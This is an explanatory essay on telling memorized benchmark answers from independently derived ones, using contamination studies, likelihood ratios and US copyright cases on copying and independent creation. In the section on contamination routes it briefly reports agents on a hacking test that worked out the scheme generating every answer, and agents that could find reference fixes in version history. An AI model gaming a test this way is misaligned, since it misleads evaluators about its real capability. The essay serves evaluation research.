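# Telling memorized answers from independently derived ones in AI capability evaluations

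## What a correct answer can show about a model

A capability evaluation tests how well an AI model performs a task. Evaluators of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, often use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with stored answers or some other way to mark responses. A benchmark might contain multiple-choice biology questions, school mathematics problems, or reports of real software bugs for the model to fix. A computer usually marks the responses. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency, describes such tests as especially useful to organizations short of time, expertise or resources. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers, lists comparing models and assessing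 the risk of misuse in cyberattacks as typical purposes. A score is useful for either purpose only if it predicts how well the model will do on problems that are new to it.

People outside the developer often can't be sure whether a model saw the answer in training. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, where many benchmarks are available along with their answers. Contamination is the presence of test items, their solutions or close equivalents in a model's training data. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding et al., 2024) distinguishes leaks of the question alone from leaks that include the answer, and also distinguishes models by what the developer discloses. If the training data are public, anyone can search them for the test. The makers of models such as GPT-4 disclose nothing about their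 training data, so outsiders can only study how the model behaves.

A model can reach a correct answer in more than one way. Memorization means the model has retained specific training text, which shows in how unusually likely it is to produce that text. Derivation means the model works out the answer from the problem and general knowledge, without relying on a stored copy. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that accuracy on final answers reveals little about the process behind them.

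Recall is sometimes the right way to answer a question. Nwadike and colleagues quote an item from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, that asks for the name of the fallacy in which a lack of evidence is treated as proof. Nobody could work out the label "appeal to ignorance" from the question alone. Recall spoils a score only when the evaluator meant to measure something else, such as the ability to solve a mathematics problem or fix a bug. In many such cases, according to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), how a model reaches its answer is as important as whether the answer is correct.

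### Presence, retention and use

Saying that a model "had seen the test" can mean that the item was in its training data, that the model retained the item, or that the retained text produced the disputed answer. Showing that one of these happened does not establish the next. The answer is memorized only if the retained text produced it.

Test answers in a model's training data do not always have a lasting effect on its accuracy, and the number of copies matters a good deal. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted the correct answers to questions from seven benchmarks into a model's training data. Much of the resulting gain in accuracy faded as training went on, but a significant gain survived for items repeated 144 times. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that scores on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, rose with the number of copies of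 the test in the training data, most sharply around 100 copies. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026), tests for memorization reliably detected heavy contamination but performed near chance at telling lightly contaminated items from clean ones.

A gain in accuracy is only an indirect sign of retention, however. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit and Yildirim, 2026) shows that models can retain something from test items even when their scores show no gain. Kocyigit and Yildirim continued training small open models on 25 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, mixing five copies of two test sets, one in mathematics and one in coding, into the first 2 billion. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as their uncontaminated counterparts. Both then went through post-training, the later stage in which developers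 tune a model for particular tasks, on data free of the test items. A gap in scores opened again, above 2 percentage points in nearly every case and reaching 4 for the smallest model.

A model that has memorized a test answer does not necessarily use it when performing the task. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, trained BERT, an early and small language model, on Wikipedia text mixed with labeled examples from a classification task, including only part of the test set. They measured memorization by how much better the model filled in hidden labels for items in its training data than for items left out. They measured exploitation by the same difference in performance on the task itself, after further training on that task.

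In one setting, memorization was 15 percent and exploitation was below 1 percent, so the model had memorized labels but barely used them. In another, where the test items came early in training, exploitation reached 17 percent and exceeded measured memorization, so a model can also use information that a direct test of recall doesn't detect. The experiment shows that either quantity can exceed the other, though BERT was choosing among a handful of labels, and a modern model writing a proof or a program may behave differently.

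A model's ability to reproduce a text also doesn't reliably show that the text was in its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word when given the first half. They deleted those passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still finished about 40 percent of them. When they deleted looser matches as well, the figure fell to about 1 percent. Most of the 40 percent therefore probably came from near-copies and fragments that the exact search had missed and that were still in the training data. But some passages, such as counting sequences, were predictable enough for a model to complete without a stored copy.

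### The same text by two routes

Predictable text is the simplest case of convergence: arriving at the same answer or text as a source without having taken it from that source. Suppose a website should admit anyone aged 18 or over, but its code tests `age > 18` and so turns away people who are exactly 18. Two students get the bug as an exercise, in separate rooms. Both change the line to `age >= 18`. Their answers match to the character, and the teacher learns almost nothing about copying from that, since nearly any competent student would have typed the same thing. (Copyright law calls this independent creation and does not treat it as infringement.)

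A language model that repairs the same bug is in the same position as the students. Benchmarks built from real bugs store the original human repair as the reference solution, or gold patch. The model's repair will probably match the gold patch whether the model memorized it or derived the repair independently.

Now suppose both students also added the same comment (a note to human readers that the computer ignores): `# birthdays count, ask Marta`. The teacher would want to know how that happened. The operator `>=` is a dictated element of the answer, because the task leaves little choice about it. The comment is a free choice, because a competent solver could as easily have worded it differently or left it out. Exam fraud investigators give most weight to identical wrong answers for much the same reason. Candidates who know the material will agree on the right answers anyway, but they have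 no such reason to agree on a mistake.

### Weighing a match

Forensic scientists express this difference as a likelihood ratio, which NIST's *Probability and Likelihood Ratios* defines as a comparison of the probabilities of the evidence under two alternative propositions. For a matching answer it is:

likelihood ratio = P(match, if memorized) ÷ P(match, if derived)

A ratio of 1 means the match supports neither account over the other. Here, "memorized" must mean that a stored copy produced the answer, not merely that the training data contained a copy.

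Matching the exact wording of the comment can be much stronger evidence of memorization than matching the one-line fix. Suppose a model replaying a stored patch would reproduce the fix with probability 0.9, and a model working the problem out would write the same line with probability 0.8. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, so the match is hardly evidence. For the exact wording of the comment, the probabilities might be 0.6 and 0.001, which gives a ratio of 600.

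A ratio is not yet a verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the rule for turning it into one, the odds form of Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds of memorization before anyone compares the texts. They depend on the evidence about presence and retention. For example, a patch that was on a public website for years before training deserves higher prior odds than one that a programmer wrote last week and kept offline. The table gives the probability of memorization after each match, for three illustrative priors.

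| Prior odds, memorized to derived | After the matching fix (ratio 1.125) | After the matching comment (ratio 600) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 53% | 99.8% |
| 1 to 4 | 22% | 99.3% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 37.5% |

The matching fix barely changes any of the rows. A similar problem arose in the case of Sally Clark, whom an English court convicted of murdering her two infant sons after a paediatrician put the chance of two natural deaths in such a family at 1 in 73 million. Both murder and natural causes would account for the two deaths, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and the deaths alone cannot favor murder over natural causes. An appeal court later overturned the conviction.

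The bottom right cell illustrates a different error, the prosecutor's fallacy. The figure 0.001 is the probability of such a match if the model derived its answer, and the error would be to read it as the probability that the model derived its answer. With starting odds of 1,000 to 1 against memorization, derivation is still the more likely explanation after the comment has matched.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of many weak pieces of evidence is valid only if the pieces are independent of one another under each hypothesis. If forty lines of a program match and each has a likelihood ratio of 1.125, multiplying gives about 111. But lines of code are seldom independent, because once a programmer has chosen a loop and a variable name, many of the lines below follow from those choices. The Supreme Court of California reversed a robbery conviction in *People v. Collins* (1968) partly because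 the prosecution's expert had multiplied the frequencies of features that tend to go together, such as a beard and a mustache.

The denominator is usually the least reliable number in the calculation, because it depends on what other solvers would have written. If the comment had read `# handle edge case`, perhaps one solver in ten would have written it, and the ratio would have dropped from 600 to 6. When the denominator is measured over many items that a model never saw, it becomes a detection test's false-positive rate. NIST warns that a likelihood ratio has no "true value", and cites a DNA exercise in which participants using the same model got ratios up to 12 orders of magnitude apart. The two hypotheses also may not cover every possibility, since a model could have picked up the remark about Marta from another file by the same programmer without seeing the patch.

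### Five routes for a leaked answer

The prior odds depend on how an answer could have reached the model. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, August 2026) sorts these routes into five types by the safeguard each one defeats.

| Type | What reaches the model | Safeguard it defeats | What closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in any wording | None | Keeping the item private |
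| Derivative | The source document behind the item | Keeping the item private | Tracking sources; items that require several sources at once |
| Temporal | The outcome that the item asks about | Tracking sources, which predate the outcome | Asking only about matters still unresolved when training ended |
| Distributional | The pattern that the items follow | Writing new items after training ended | Changing names, numbers and irrelevant clauses, and reporting the effect on the score |
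| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | Every safeguard on training data | Isolating the model and reviewing its transcripts |

Angulo and colleagues give an example of derivative contamination in which a private clinical genomics benchmark is compromised from the start if its items come from published case reports that were in the training data. In July 2026 NIST announced a testing program that withholds its datasets from developers to limit contamination, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. By Angulo and colleagues' account, withholding the data prevents only direct contamination.

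Acquired contamination can occur without any test material in the training data. An agent, meaning a model that can run commands and use tools, may find the human fix in the version history of the program it is repairing. Angulo and colleagues also include an episode from July 2026, in which agents taking a hacking test worked out, within hours, the scheme that generates the answer to every task. Those agents reasoned their way to the answers, but not by using the skill the test was supposed to measure. Angulo and colleagues therefore count prior access as contamination only when it lets a system reach its score by some route other than the claimed capability. Their definition requires the system to use the access, whereas Ravaut and colleagues require only that the test material be present.

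Readers of a published score can seldom tell which routes to a correct answer were open to the model. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine the first capability score in each of 38 documents, which included benchmark papers, third-party reports and system cards (the documents that developers issue with new models). Five percent of the documents fully reported a control against direct contamination, and none fully reported one against derivative contamination. For acquired contamination the rate was also 5 percent, or one of the 21 documents where the model had any channel to outside information. No document addressed all five types. None of the twelve system cards fully reported any of the eight points in the coding scheme, which Angulo and colleagues attribute to the number of evaluations a card has to cover in limited space.

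The coders also disagreed a good deal about how to code the documents. Their agreement on the eight points, measured by kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. One coder who recoded some of the documents scored 0.84 against their own earlier codes. The zeros overstate the disagreement, because kappa can be near 0 when nearly every document gets the same code, even if the coders mostly agree. For derivative and distributional contamination, almost every code was "absent", and the coders gave the same code to 79 percent of documents.

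The main difficulty is acquired contamination, on which the coders agreed for 55 percent of documents. Ten of their eighteen remaining disputes were about whether this type could apply to the evaluation at all. The agreement figures cover one pair of coders and 29 documents, so it is hard to tell whether the manual or the coders were at fault. For now, an evaluator who tries to set prior odds from a system card will mostly have to write "unknown", which is a valid entry on the disclosure form proposed by Angulo and colleagues.

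## How courts infer copying and recognize independent creation

Under US copyright law, two identical works are both lawful if neither author copied from the other, so a court faced with a match has to work out how the later work came about. Writing for the Supreme Court in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc*, Justice O'Connor (1991) imagined two poets who know nothing of each other and compose the same poem. Each poet can hold a copyright because each poem is original in the legal sense, which requires only that its author created it independently and with a little creativity.

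Patent law is stricter than copyright law, since an inventor can infringe a patent without ever having heard of it. Judge Richard Posner (1997) gives a practical reason for the difference in *Ty, Inc. v. GMA Accessories, Inc.*, which is that no poet or composer could search every copyrighted work for a match, especially since unpublished and unregistered works have copyright too. Courts took time to accept independent creation as a defense in copyright cases. The treatise writer William Patry (2005) reports in *Independent Creation* that an appeals court in 1910 upheld Judge Learned Hand's ruling that it was no defense, and that Hand disowned the ruling only in 1936.

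A copyright owner has to prove both that the defendant copied in fact and that the defendant took enough protected material for the copying to be unlawful. Balganesh and Menell (2022) point out in *Proving Copying* that courts and scholars have given the factual question far less attention. That question is also closer to an evaluator's problem of determining whether a stored copy produced the answer.

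### Access and probative similarity

Defendants seldom confess and eyewitnesses are rare, so most plaintiffs rely on circumstantial evidence of copying. Balganesh and Menell sort this evidence by when it arises: the defendant's access to the work before the copying, traces left during it (such as the internet address of a computer that downloaded a film), and the similarity between the two works afterward. Traces are uncommon, so courts rely mostly on access and similarity.

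Access means a reasonable opportunity to have seen or heard the earlier work. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the defendant actually saw or heard it, but a bare possibility isn't enough. Without access there can be no copying. *There's No Such Thing as Independent Creation* (2023), by the law professor Christopher Buccafusco, gives the example of a Wu-Tang Clan album that exists in a single copy. Buccafusco has never heard the album, so any song he wrote that resembled one of its tracks would have to be an independent creation.

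The similarities also have to be probative, meaning that they point to copying rather than to some other cause. Many stuffed pigs have curly tails and many rock songs use blues progressions, as Buccafusco notes, because those features are standard in their genres. (Courts confusingly use "substantial similarity" both for this test and for the later question of whether the defendant took too much.)

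The defendant can answer with evidence of independent creation, such as dated drafts or testimony from people who saw the work being made. Patry insists that this is a denial of copying and not a separate defense. On that view, the plaintiff keeps the burden of persuasion, so the defendant wins if the evidence is evenly balanced. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the point agree, but some panels in New York have gotten it wrong.

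### Striking similarity

Courts sometimes infer access from similarity alone, when two works are so alike that coincidence, independent creation and a shared source are all implausible. They call this striking similarity. The remaining explanation is that the defendant copied the work, which requires access to it.

A plaintiff has to rule out a lot before a court will infer copying, as Ronald Selle found when he sued the Bee Gees. The 1984 appeals court opinion in *Selle v. Gibb*, which Charles Cronin reproduces with a comment, describes how Selle wrote "Let It End" in a day in 1975, played it two or three times around Chicago, and sent it to eleven music companies, eight of which returned it. The Bee Gees recorded "How Deep Is Your Love" near Paris in 1977. Selle's expert, the music professor Arrand Parsons, found that 24 notes in the opening eight bars matched in pitch and position, out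 of 34 in Selle's song and 40 in the Bee Gees'. He testified that the composers could not have worked independently. The jury found for Selle, but the trial judge set the verdict aside and the appeals court agreed.

Selle had shown only a bare possibility of access. The Bee Gees had a work tape on which the brothers hum and sing fragments of the tune while a keyboard player picks them out. The tape seems to miss the very beginning of the process, but nobody contradicted the witnesses who described it.

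Parsons also never said how unusual the matching passages were. The defense had prepared a second tape that mixed the two songs with passages from Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, a Lennon–McCartney song and two earlier tunes by Barry Gibb. Played on the same instrument, they all sounded at least superficially alike, and Parsons did not address them. In likelihood-ratio terms, Parsons counted the matching notes but did not estimate how often songwriters who had never heard "Let It End" would produce them. Even Maurice Gibb mistook part of Selle's song for the Bee Gees' own. Cronin observes that this mistake confirms the melodies are similar but has no bearing on whether the Bee Gees had access to Selle's song.

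The court wanted some evidence besides the songs' similarity that Selle's song could have reached the Bee Gees. Cronin notes that critics have found this too hard on plaintiffs. Thirteen years later Posner, on the same court, read the decision more loosely. He took a resemblance close enough to make independent creation highly unlikely as evidence of access in itself, though the defendant can rebut it.

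### A toy pig and a crystal angel

Ty, the maker of Beanie Babies, began selling a bean-bag pig called Squealer in 1993. Three years later a competitor, GMA, brought out Preston the Pig, which Judge Posner found nearly identical when he decided the dispute between them. The resemblance alone did not settle whether GMA had copied Squealer, because "a similarity may be striking without being suspicious," Posner wrote. For example, two people who photograph Niagara Falls from the same spot in the same weather will get the same picture without copying each other.

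Preston was suspicious because it resembled Squealer but nothing in the public domain, which anyone may copy. Neither toy looked much like the real pigs in a photograph Posner attached to the opinion. Shops sold many lifelike stuffed pigs, so the manufacturing process probably had not forced the two toys to look alike.

GMA offered an affidavit from its designer, Janet Salmon, who swore that she had never looked at a Squealer before submitting her design. Posner assumed that this was true but still found it weak evidence, because Salmon's drawing looked much less like Squealer than the finished toy did. The drawing had a stubby snout and a ribbon, which the production model lacked. Someone had apparently changed the design before production, and GMA did not explain how, so the affidavit did not establish that the final version was created independently.

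GMA also sold a cow that was almost a duplicate of Ty's, and it did not contest the injunction against the cow. Posner reasoned that a company with access to Ty's cow probably had access to its pig. In *Revisiting Ty v. GMA*, the law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2024) writes that she has never been convinced that the pigs were substantially similar. A color picture of the cows showed a much closer match, and she thinks it plausible that the cows influenced the court's view of the pigs. The cow is reasonable evidence of access, but it can't replace a comparison of the pigs. Posner was upholding only a preliminary injunction, and he stressed that the facts were tentative.

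In *Mag Jewelry Co., Inc. v. Cherokee, Inc.*, Judge Kermit Lipez (2007) reached the opposite result on an even closer match. Mag Jewelry held a copyright in a small crystal angel and found the same angel on necklaces at Target. Target's supplier, Style Accessories, said it had adapted a piece bought from Alan Gregerman, a Rhode Island jeweler, who testified that he had created the angel in 1994 at a customer's request. The deciding question was therefore whether Gregerman had copied Mag.

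Mag had evidence that it displayed its angel at Rhode Island trade shows between 1992 and 1994, but none that Gregerman had attended. It called Gregerman as a witness but did not ask him whether he had. Mag's first documented sale came in March 1995, months after Gregerman had started selling his version. The trial judge ruled for the defendants without sending the case to the jury, and the appeals court affirmed. Both courts held that Mag lacked the evidence for a reasonable jury to find that Gregerman had not designed the angel independently, so neither had to decide whether he had.

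The angels were identical, but the design was so simple that the match was weak evidence of copying. A round stone made the head, a teardrop the body and two oblongs the wings, with a metal ring for a halo, and all the stones came in standard commercial sizes. Lipez wrote that such simplicity made independent creation "highly plausible" and that similarity alone could not establish access. A jeweler with four stones had few other ways to make an angel, far fewer than a toy designer had to make a pig.

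The ruling also shows how a court's question differs from an evaluator's. Style copied Gregerman's angel, but if Gregerman created it independently, Style copied nothing of Mag's. Similarly, a model might have memorized a bug fix from a programmer who happened to write the same line as the benchmark's reference solution. The model took nothing from the benchmark, but it did not derive the answer either, so its score predicts performance on new problems no better than if it had memorized the reference solution.

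### Shared errors and planted entries

Courts give special weight to shared mistakes, as exam fraud investigators do. An 1847 treatise quoted by Balganesh and Menell calls shared inaccuracies the strongest proof of copying short of direct evidence. Buccafusco cites a modern case in which two companies' hair-styling mannequins both had a mistaken second hairline. The court in *Selle* listed other signs of copying: unexpected departures from a song's normal meter, unusually intricate passages, and clumsy changes that look like an attempt at disguise.

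Some publishers plant errors to detect copying. In *Feist*, a Kansas telephone company called Rural refused to license its listings to Feist, which published a directory for a much larger area. Feist used the listings anyway. It hired people to check them and add street addresses, but 1,309 of its 46,878 listings still matched Rural's exactly. Most of those matches would have proved little by themselves, because any accurate directory of the same subscribers would contain the same names, towns and numbers. But four of the matching listings were fictitious entries that Rural had planted, and Feist could not have found them through its own research.

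The Supreme Court had no doubt that Feist had copied telephone listings, but it ruled for Feist because names and telephone numbers are facts, which nobody can own, and putting them in alphabetical order is not creative. Evidence of copying can therefore come from material that copyright does not protect.

A shared error is much weaker evidence of copying if many people would have made it anyway, as with a common misspelling. Two authors may also have copied the error from the same older book rather than from each other.

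### How access and similarity combine

Under the inverse ratio rule, the stronger a plaintiff's evidence of access, the less similarity the plaintiff needs to show, and vice versa. Balganesh and Menell defend the rule as ordinary reasoning from circumstantial evidence. If a plaintiff can show only that the defendant belonged to a library that owned the book, copying is a fair inference when the two texts are, say, 70 percent alike. If library records show that the defendant borrowed the book, 10 percent similarity might be enough.

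The odds form of Bayes' theorem gives the same result. A civil plaintiff must show that copying is more likely than not, which means posterior odds above 1. If library membership puts the prior odds at 1 to 100, the similarities need a likelihood ratio above 100. If the borrowing record raises the odds to 1 to 2, a ratio above 2 is enough. (The odds are illustrative.)

Balganesh and Menell also use the likelihood ratio, and their formula is correct, but their explanation reverses the conditional. They describe the probability of the evidence given copying as the probability of copying given the evidence, which is the confusion behind the prosecutor's fallacy. Their percentages can also mislead, because they don't measure how likely the matching parts were without copying. They write that copying is most probable when two works are identical, with an exception for a common source. The crystal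 angels were identical, but the match was weak evidence even without a common source, because a simple design left so little to choose.

The trade-off between similarity and access has a limit. Courts can infer copying from overwhelming similarity without any evidence of access, but they can't infer it from access when there is no similarity. Balganesh and Menell explain that copying requires earlier access to the original, while access doesn't always lead to copying.

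Problems with the rule began in 1977, when the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied it at the wrong stage of a case. The court let strong evidence of access lower the similarity needed to show that copying was *unlawful*, but how easily a defendant could have seen a work has no bearing on whether the defendant took too much of it. A panel of the court applied the rule correctly in 2018, in a dispute over Nike's Michael Jordan logo. Two years later, in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin*, a larger panel abandoned the rule, partly reasoning that it made copying too easy to prove for certain kinds of work. The table shows the positions of several circuits as Balganesh and Menell described them in 2022.

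| Federal appeals court | Position on the inverse ratio rule |
|---|---|
| Second Circuit (includes New York) | Applies it, usually without using the name |
| Fifth and Eleventh Circuits | Do not require it |
| Sixth Circuit | Recognized it in 1999; questioned its future in 2020 without deciding |
| Seventh Circuit (includes Chicago) | Lets strong similarity offset weak access, but has not endorsed the reverse |
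| Ninth Circuit (includes California) | Abandoned it in 2020 |

Balganesh and Menell are more persuasive about evidence, since the Ninth Circuit could have kept the rule for factual copying and dropped it everywhere else. The practical difference may be modest. Courts there still infer copying from access and similarity, and a juror who weighs the two together will accept less of one when there is more of the other, even without the rule.

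### Can anyone know that a work is independent?

Buccafusco thinks nobody can answer the question courts ask, which is whether an author created something afresh or reproduced something already encountered. Buccafusco argues that this distinction rests on outdated psychology, and that a realistic account of memory does not clearly separate the two. Because unconscious copying also counts as copying under the law, authors often cannot say whether they copied, and outsiders are even less able to tell.

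Courts still have to decide whether a defendant copied, and Buccafusco believes their decisions favor plaintiffs, along with older and wealthier creators. The Copyright Office registers works without any meaningful check on their originality. A plaintiff can get to a jury by showing that the defendant probably encountered the work and that the two works are similar enough to make copying possible. When most people can easily get hold of most works, this standard comes close to assuming copying. Buccafusco's most radical proposal is to stop asking about copying and ask only whether the new work differs enough from earlier ones.

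Patry's older defense of the doctrine answers part of this. Without the doctrine, people who copied nothing would be liable, and copyrights would start to work like patents, particularly in popular music, where similarities often come from the nature of the material. If the plaintiff also carries the burden of persuasion, uncertainty ought to help the defendant. On that view, the bias Buccafusco describes is a reason to enforce the burden properly. Buccafusco does suggest treating the two sides more equally, as a milder remedy.

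A stronger reply comes from Buccafusco's own examples. Someone who has never heard the single-copy album cannot have copied it, and two companies that make the same odd mistake almost certainly did not make it independently. These answers are clear enough for a civil court, which only has to decide whether copying is more likely than not. Sometimes there is also direct evidence of the creative process, such as the Bee Gees' tape. Buccafusco is much more persuasive about the cases in between, such as a short, catchy melody by a songwriter who has listened to the radio for forty years. There, access is nearly certain and the similarity is unremarkable, so neither does much to show whether the songwriter copied. A model trained on a large part of the public web is often in the same position when it takes a public benchmark.

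Evaluators could not adopt Buccafusco's radical remedy, however. Copyright law might not need to ask where a work came from, because it could still reward authors for making something different. But the best answer to a test item may be the same as the one the model memorized, and the test was supposed to find out whether the model derived it.

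## How courts filter out what function and convention dictate

Two programs that do the same job will resemble each other even if they were written independently. In US software cases, courts therefore set aside the parts that the job explains before they decide whether a defendant took too much. Judge John Walker (1992) laid out the usual procedure in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.*, a decision of the federal appeals court in New York. He meant it to settle what copyright protects rather than whether anyone copied, which limits how much of it an evaluator can use.

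### A copied program and its rewrite

Computer Associates sold a job scheduler, a program that decides when a computer runs each task, for IBM mainframes. Each mainframe used one of three operating systems, and a program written for one would not normally run on another. Computer Associates therefore routed all the scheduler's requests to the operating system through a component called Adapter, which translated them into the form that system required.

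Altai had a rival scheduler, Zeke, that ran on only one of the three systems. To help move it to a second, James Williams of Altai recruited a friend, Claude Arney, from Computer Associates. Arney had worked on Adapter and took its source code with him, in breach of his employment agreements. He persuaded Williams that Zeke needed a similar component, without saying where the idea came from, and wrote two versions of it in four months. Arney copied about 30 percent of the code in this component, called Oscar, from Adapter, and nobody else at Altai knew he had done so.

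Altai learned of the copying when Computer Associates sued in 1988. Williams had Arney point out the copied sections, but never looked at Adapter's code himself. Altai locked away Arney's copy of the Adapter code, kept him out of the project, and gave the rewrite to eight programmers who had not worked on Oscar. They received a description of the operating system services involved and took about six months to replace the copied code. Altai accepted liability for the first version, which cost it $364,444. The appeal concerned the rewrite, Oscar 3.5, which contained none of Adapter's source code but, according to Computer Associates, kept much of its structure.

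Programmers call this kind of precaution a clean room. Altai's was not perfectly clean, because the company wanted to keep as much of the old Oscar as it legitimately could, and the plan for a separate component had come from Arney. The trial judge and Walker both assumed that Altai had access to Adapter during the rewrite. Altai won on Oscar 3.5, but neither judge found that its programmers had created the whole program independently. The appeals court also sent back a separate claim that the rewrite still used Computer Associates' trade secrets. Effross (1993) notes in *Assaying Computer Associates v. Altai* that the court had first rejected this claim and changed its mind in December 1992, without changing its copyright test.

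### Abstraction, filtration and comparison

Walker was reacting against a 1986 decision, *Whelan v. Jaslow*, about a program for running a dental laboratory. The court treated the program's overall purpose as its unprotected idea and everything not necessary to that purpose as protected expression. Since there are many ways to write such a program, almost all of the program's structure could count as expression. Walker objected that a program consists of smaller routines, each with its own purpose, so it contains many ideas.

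In the first of his three steps, abstraction, the court maps those ideas by retracing the designer's work from the code back to the program's purpose. Judge David Ebel (1993), who adopted the test for another appeals court in *The Gates Rubber Co. v. Bando Chemical Industries Ltd.*, listed six levels that are often enough: main purpose, overall structure, modules, algorithms and data structures, source code, and object code (the ones and zeros that the machine runs). Suppose a program's purpose is to collect debts. Its structure might be one module that finds overdue accounts and another that writes the collection letters. An algorithm might sort the accounts by age, and the source code would contain the instructions and variable names.

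In the second step, filtration, the court goes through each level and removes what copyright does not protect. Besides ideas, Walker excluded elements dictated by efficiency, required by something outside the program, or taken from the public domain. Ebel's list also includes facts and processes.

The last step, comparison, covers only what remains, which Walker called the "golden nugget". The court decides whether the defendant copied any of it and how important the copied part is to the plaintiff's program as a whole.

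After filtering, almost nothing in Oscar 3.5 was left to compare with Adapter. Virtually none of its lines of code were identical to Adapter's. The two programs shared some parameter lists (the information that one part of a program passes to another) and some macros (single instructions that start a whole sequence of operations), but most of these were in the public domain or followed from what the program had to do. Both programs requested similar services from the operating system, but the operating system and the scheduler determined which services they needed. The trial judge gave no weight to their similar organizational charts because they were "so simple and obvious" to anyone who knew what the programs did. Walker affirmed the ruling for Altai.

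### Merger

Walker traced the efficiency ground to *Baker v. Selden*, an 1879 Supreme Court case about bookkeeping. Selden had published a book that explained a new accounting system and included ruled forms for using it. Baker then published forms with much the same lines and headings. The Court held that copyright in the book gave Selden no rights over the system. Since nobody could use the system without forms of that kind, anyone could copy the forms too.

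The doctrine of merger grew from this case. When there is essentially only one way to express an idea, the expression merges with the idea and copyright protects neither. Courts have accepted the wording of a sweepstakes rule as one example. In software, Walker extended the doctrine to cases where a programmer could in theory write a routine in countless ways, but only one or two are efficient enough to be workable. Digital Law Online's *Applying The AFC Test*, a chapter of a legal treatise, reports that Judge Jon Newman wanted experts to tell him whether a wide variety of source code could perform the function or whether very few variations were possible.

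Courts have two reasons for the doctrine. The familiar one is that protecting the only good way to do something would give the first author a monopoly over the thing itself. Walker also gave a second reason, which concerns proof and would hold even without copyright law. Because programmers all aim for efficiency, several working independently may well arrive at the same design. He concluded that a shared efficient structure points to independent creation about as readily as to copying, and is "not particularly probative of copying". Its likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1.

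### Scènes à faire

*Scènes à faire*, French for "scenes that must be done", are the stock elements of a subject or genre. Walker's example was a dispute over several works about the Hindenburg disaster, in which the same court had refused to protect German beer halls and greetings of "Heil Hitler" because any story set in Nazi Germany was likely to include them.

The software equivalent is whatever a programmer's circumstances or training would normally produce. Walker cited a case about teleprompter software in which any such program would contain the plaintiff's four modules. He also listed outside factors that restrict a programmer's choices, including the hardware, compatibility with other programs, the needs of the customer's industry, and accepted programming practice. Butler (1992) complains in *Pragmatism in Software Copyright* that it is unclear how these factors differ from efficiency.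 The overlap is much less of a problem for an evaluator than for legal doctrine, because an independent programmer would probably have made the same choice whether efficiency or an outside factor dictated it.

Judge Michael Park (2024) applied similar reasoning to music in *Structured Asset Sales, LLC v. Sheeran*, though without using the French term. Structured Asset Sales, a firm that buys royalty rights, owned one ninth of the royalties from Marvin Gaye's "Let's Get It On" and sued Ed Sheeran over "Thinking Out Loud". The firm claimed the combination of a four-chord progression and a rhythm in which the second and fourth chord changes come slightly early, because neither was protectable alone. Park held that the combination was also too commonplace to protect. To decide whether a selection of ordinary elements is original, his court considers how many options the author had, what outside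 factors ruled some of them out, and whether earlier uses had made the choice "garden variety".

Sheeran's expert had found the combination in at least two older songs, "Georgy Girl" and "Since I Lost My Baby". The firm's expert replied that it was missing from the best-known recordings of both. Park thought this made no difference, because Sheeran cited the songs to show that the combination was not original, not to claim that he and Gaye's co-writer had both borrowed from them. It therefore didn't matter whether either songwriter had heard them.

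Park's three factors are close to what an evaluator would want to know about a match, but the third needs a different kind of evidence. Two earlier songs can show that a combination is not new without showing that it is common. If it appeared in 2 songs out of 100,000, it would be unoriginal, and its appearance in a third song could still be suspicious. (Park also called the chord progression "ubiquitous", so the match with Gaye's song was probably weak evidence of copying too.)

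### Thin and thick protection

The amount of expression left after filtration determines how closely someone has to copy a work to infringe it. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) explains how protection ranges from thin to thick. A news report that mainly conveys facts has thin protection, so copying its wording may infringe but restating its content does not. A novel has thick protection, and a writer who changes every sentence can still infringe by reproducing its characters, relationships and plot. Park observed that any copyright in the Gaye combination would have been thin. Even with a thin copyright, the firm would have lost, because one of the four chords was different in Sheeran's song.

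Protection can also change over time. Haviv and colleagues point out that courts filter a work as of the date of the alleged infringement, by which time a once-creative choice may have become an industry standard. They cite the Java programming interfaces in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), although the Supreme Court only assumed that copyright covered those interfaces and decided the case on fair use. Timing matters for evaluators too, because a match on an unusual coding habit is much weaker evidence of memorization if the habit became routine between the writing of the reference solution and the model's training.

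Haviv and colleagues mainly argue that memorization should not be equated with copying in the legal sense, because either can occur without the other. A language model that recites someone's telephone number has memorized it, but hasn't copied it in the legal sense because nobody owns a telephone number. An image model can draw a recognizable Super Mario in pictures that, as far as Haviv and colleagues know, match nothing in its training data. Those pictures may still infringe, since copyright protects the character as well as particular drawings of it. They also complain that researchers who extract text from models often supply much of it themselves, for instance by prompting with lines from *The Great Gatsby* to get more of the book.

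The legal scholars A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann disagree. They argue that a model that has memorized a text is itself a copy of that text under copyright law, and a German court has taken a similar view. Haviv and colleagues respond that an encrypted file of a book contains all the book's information, but it would be odd to call the file a copy if nobody has the key. The comparison works better for passages that researchers can extract only with elaborate prompts than for those that a model produces from a prompt of a few words.

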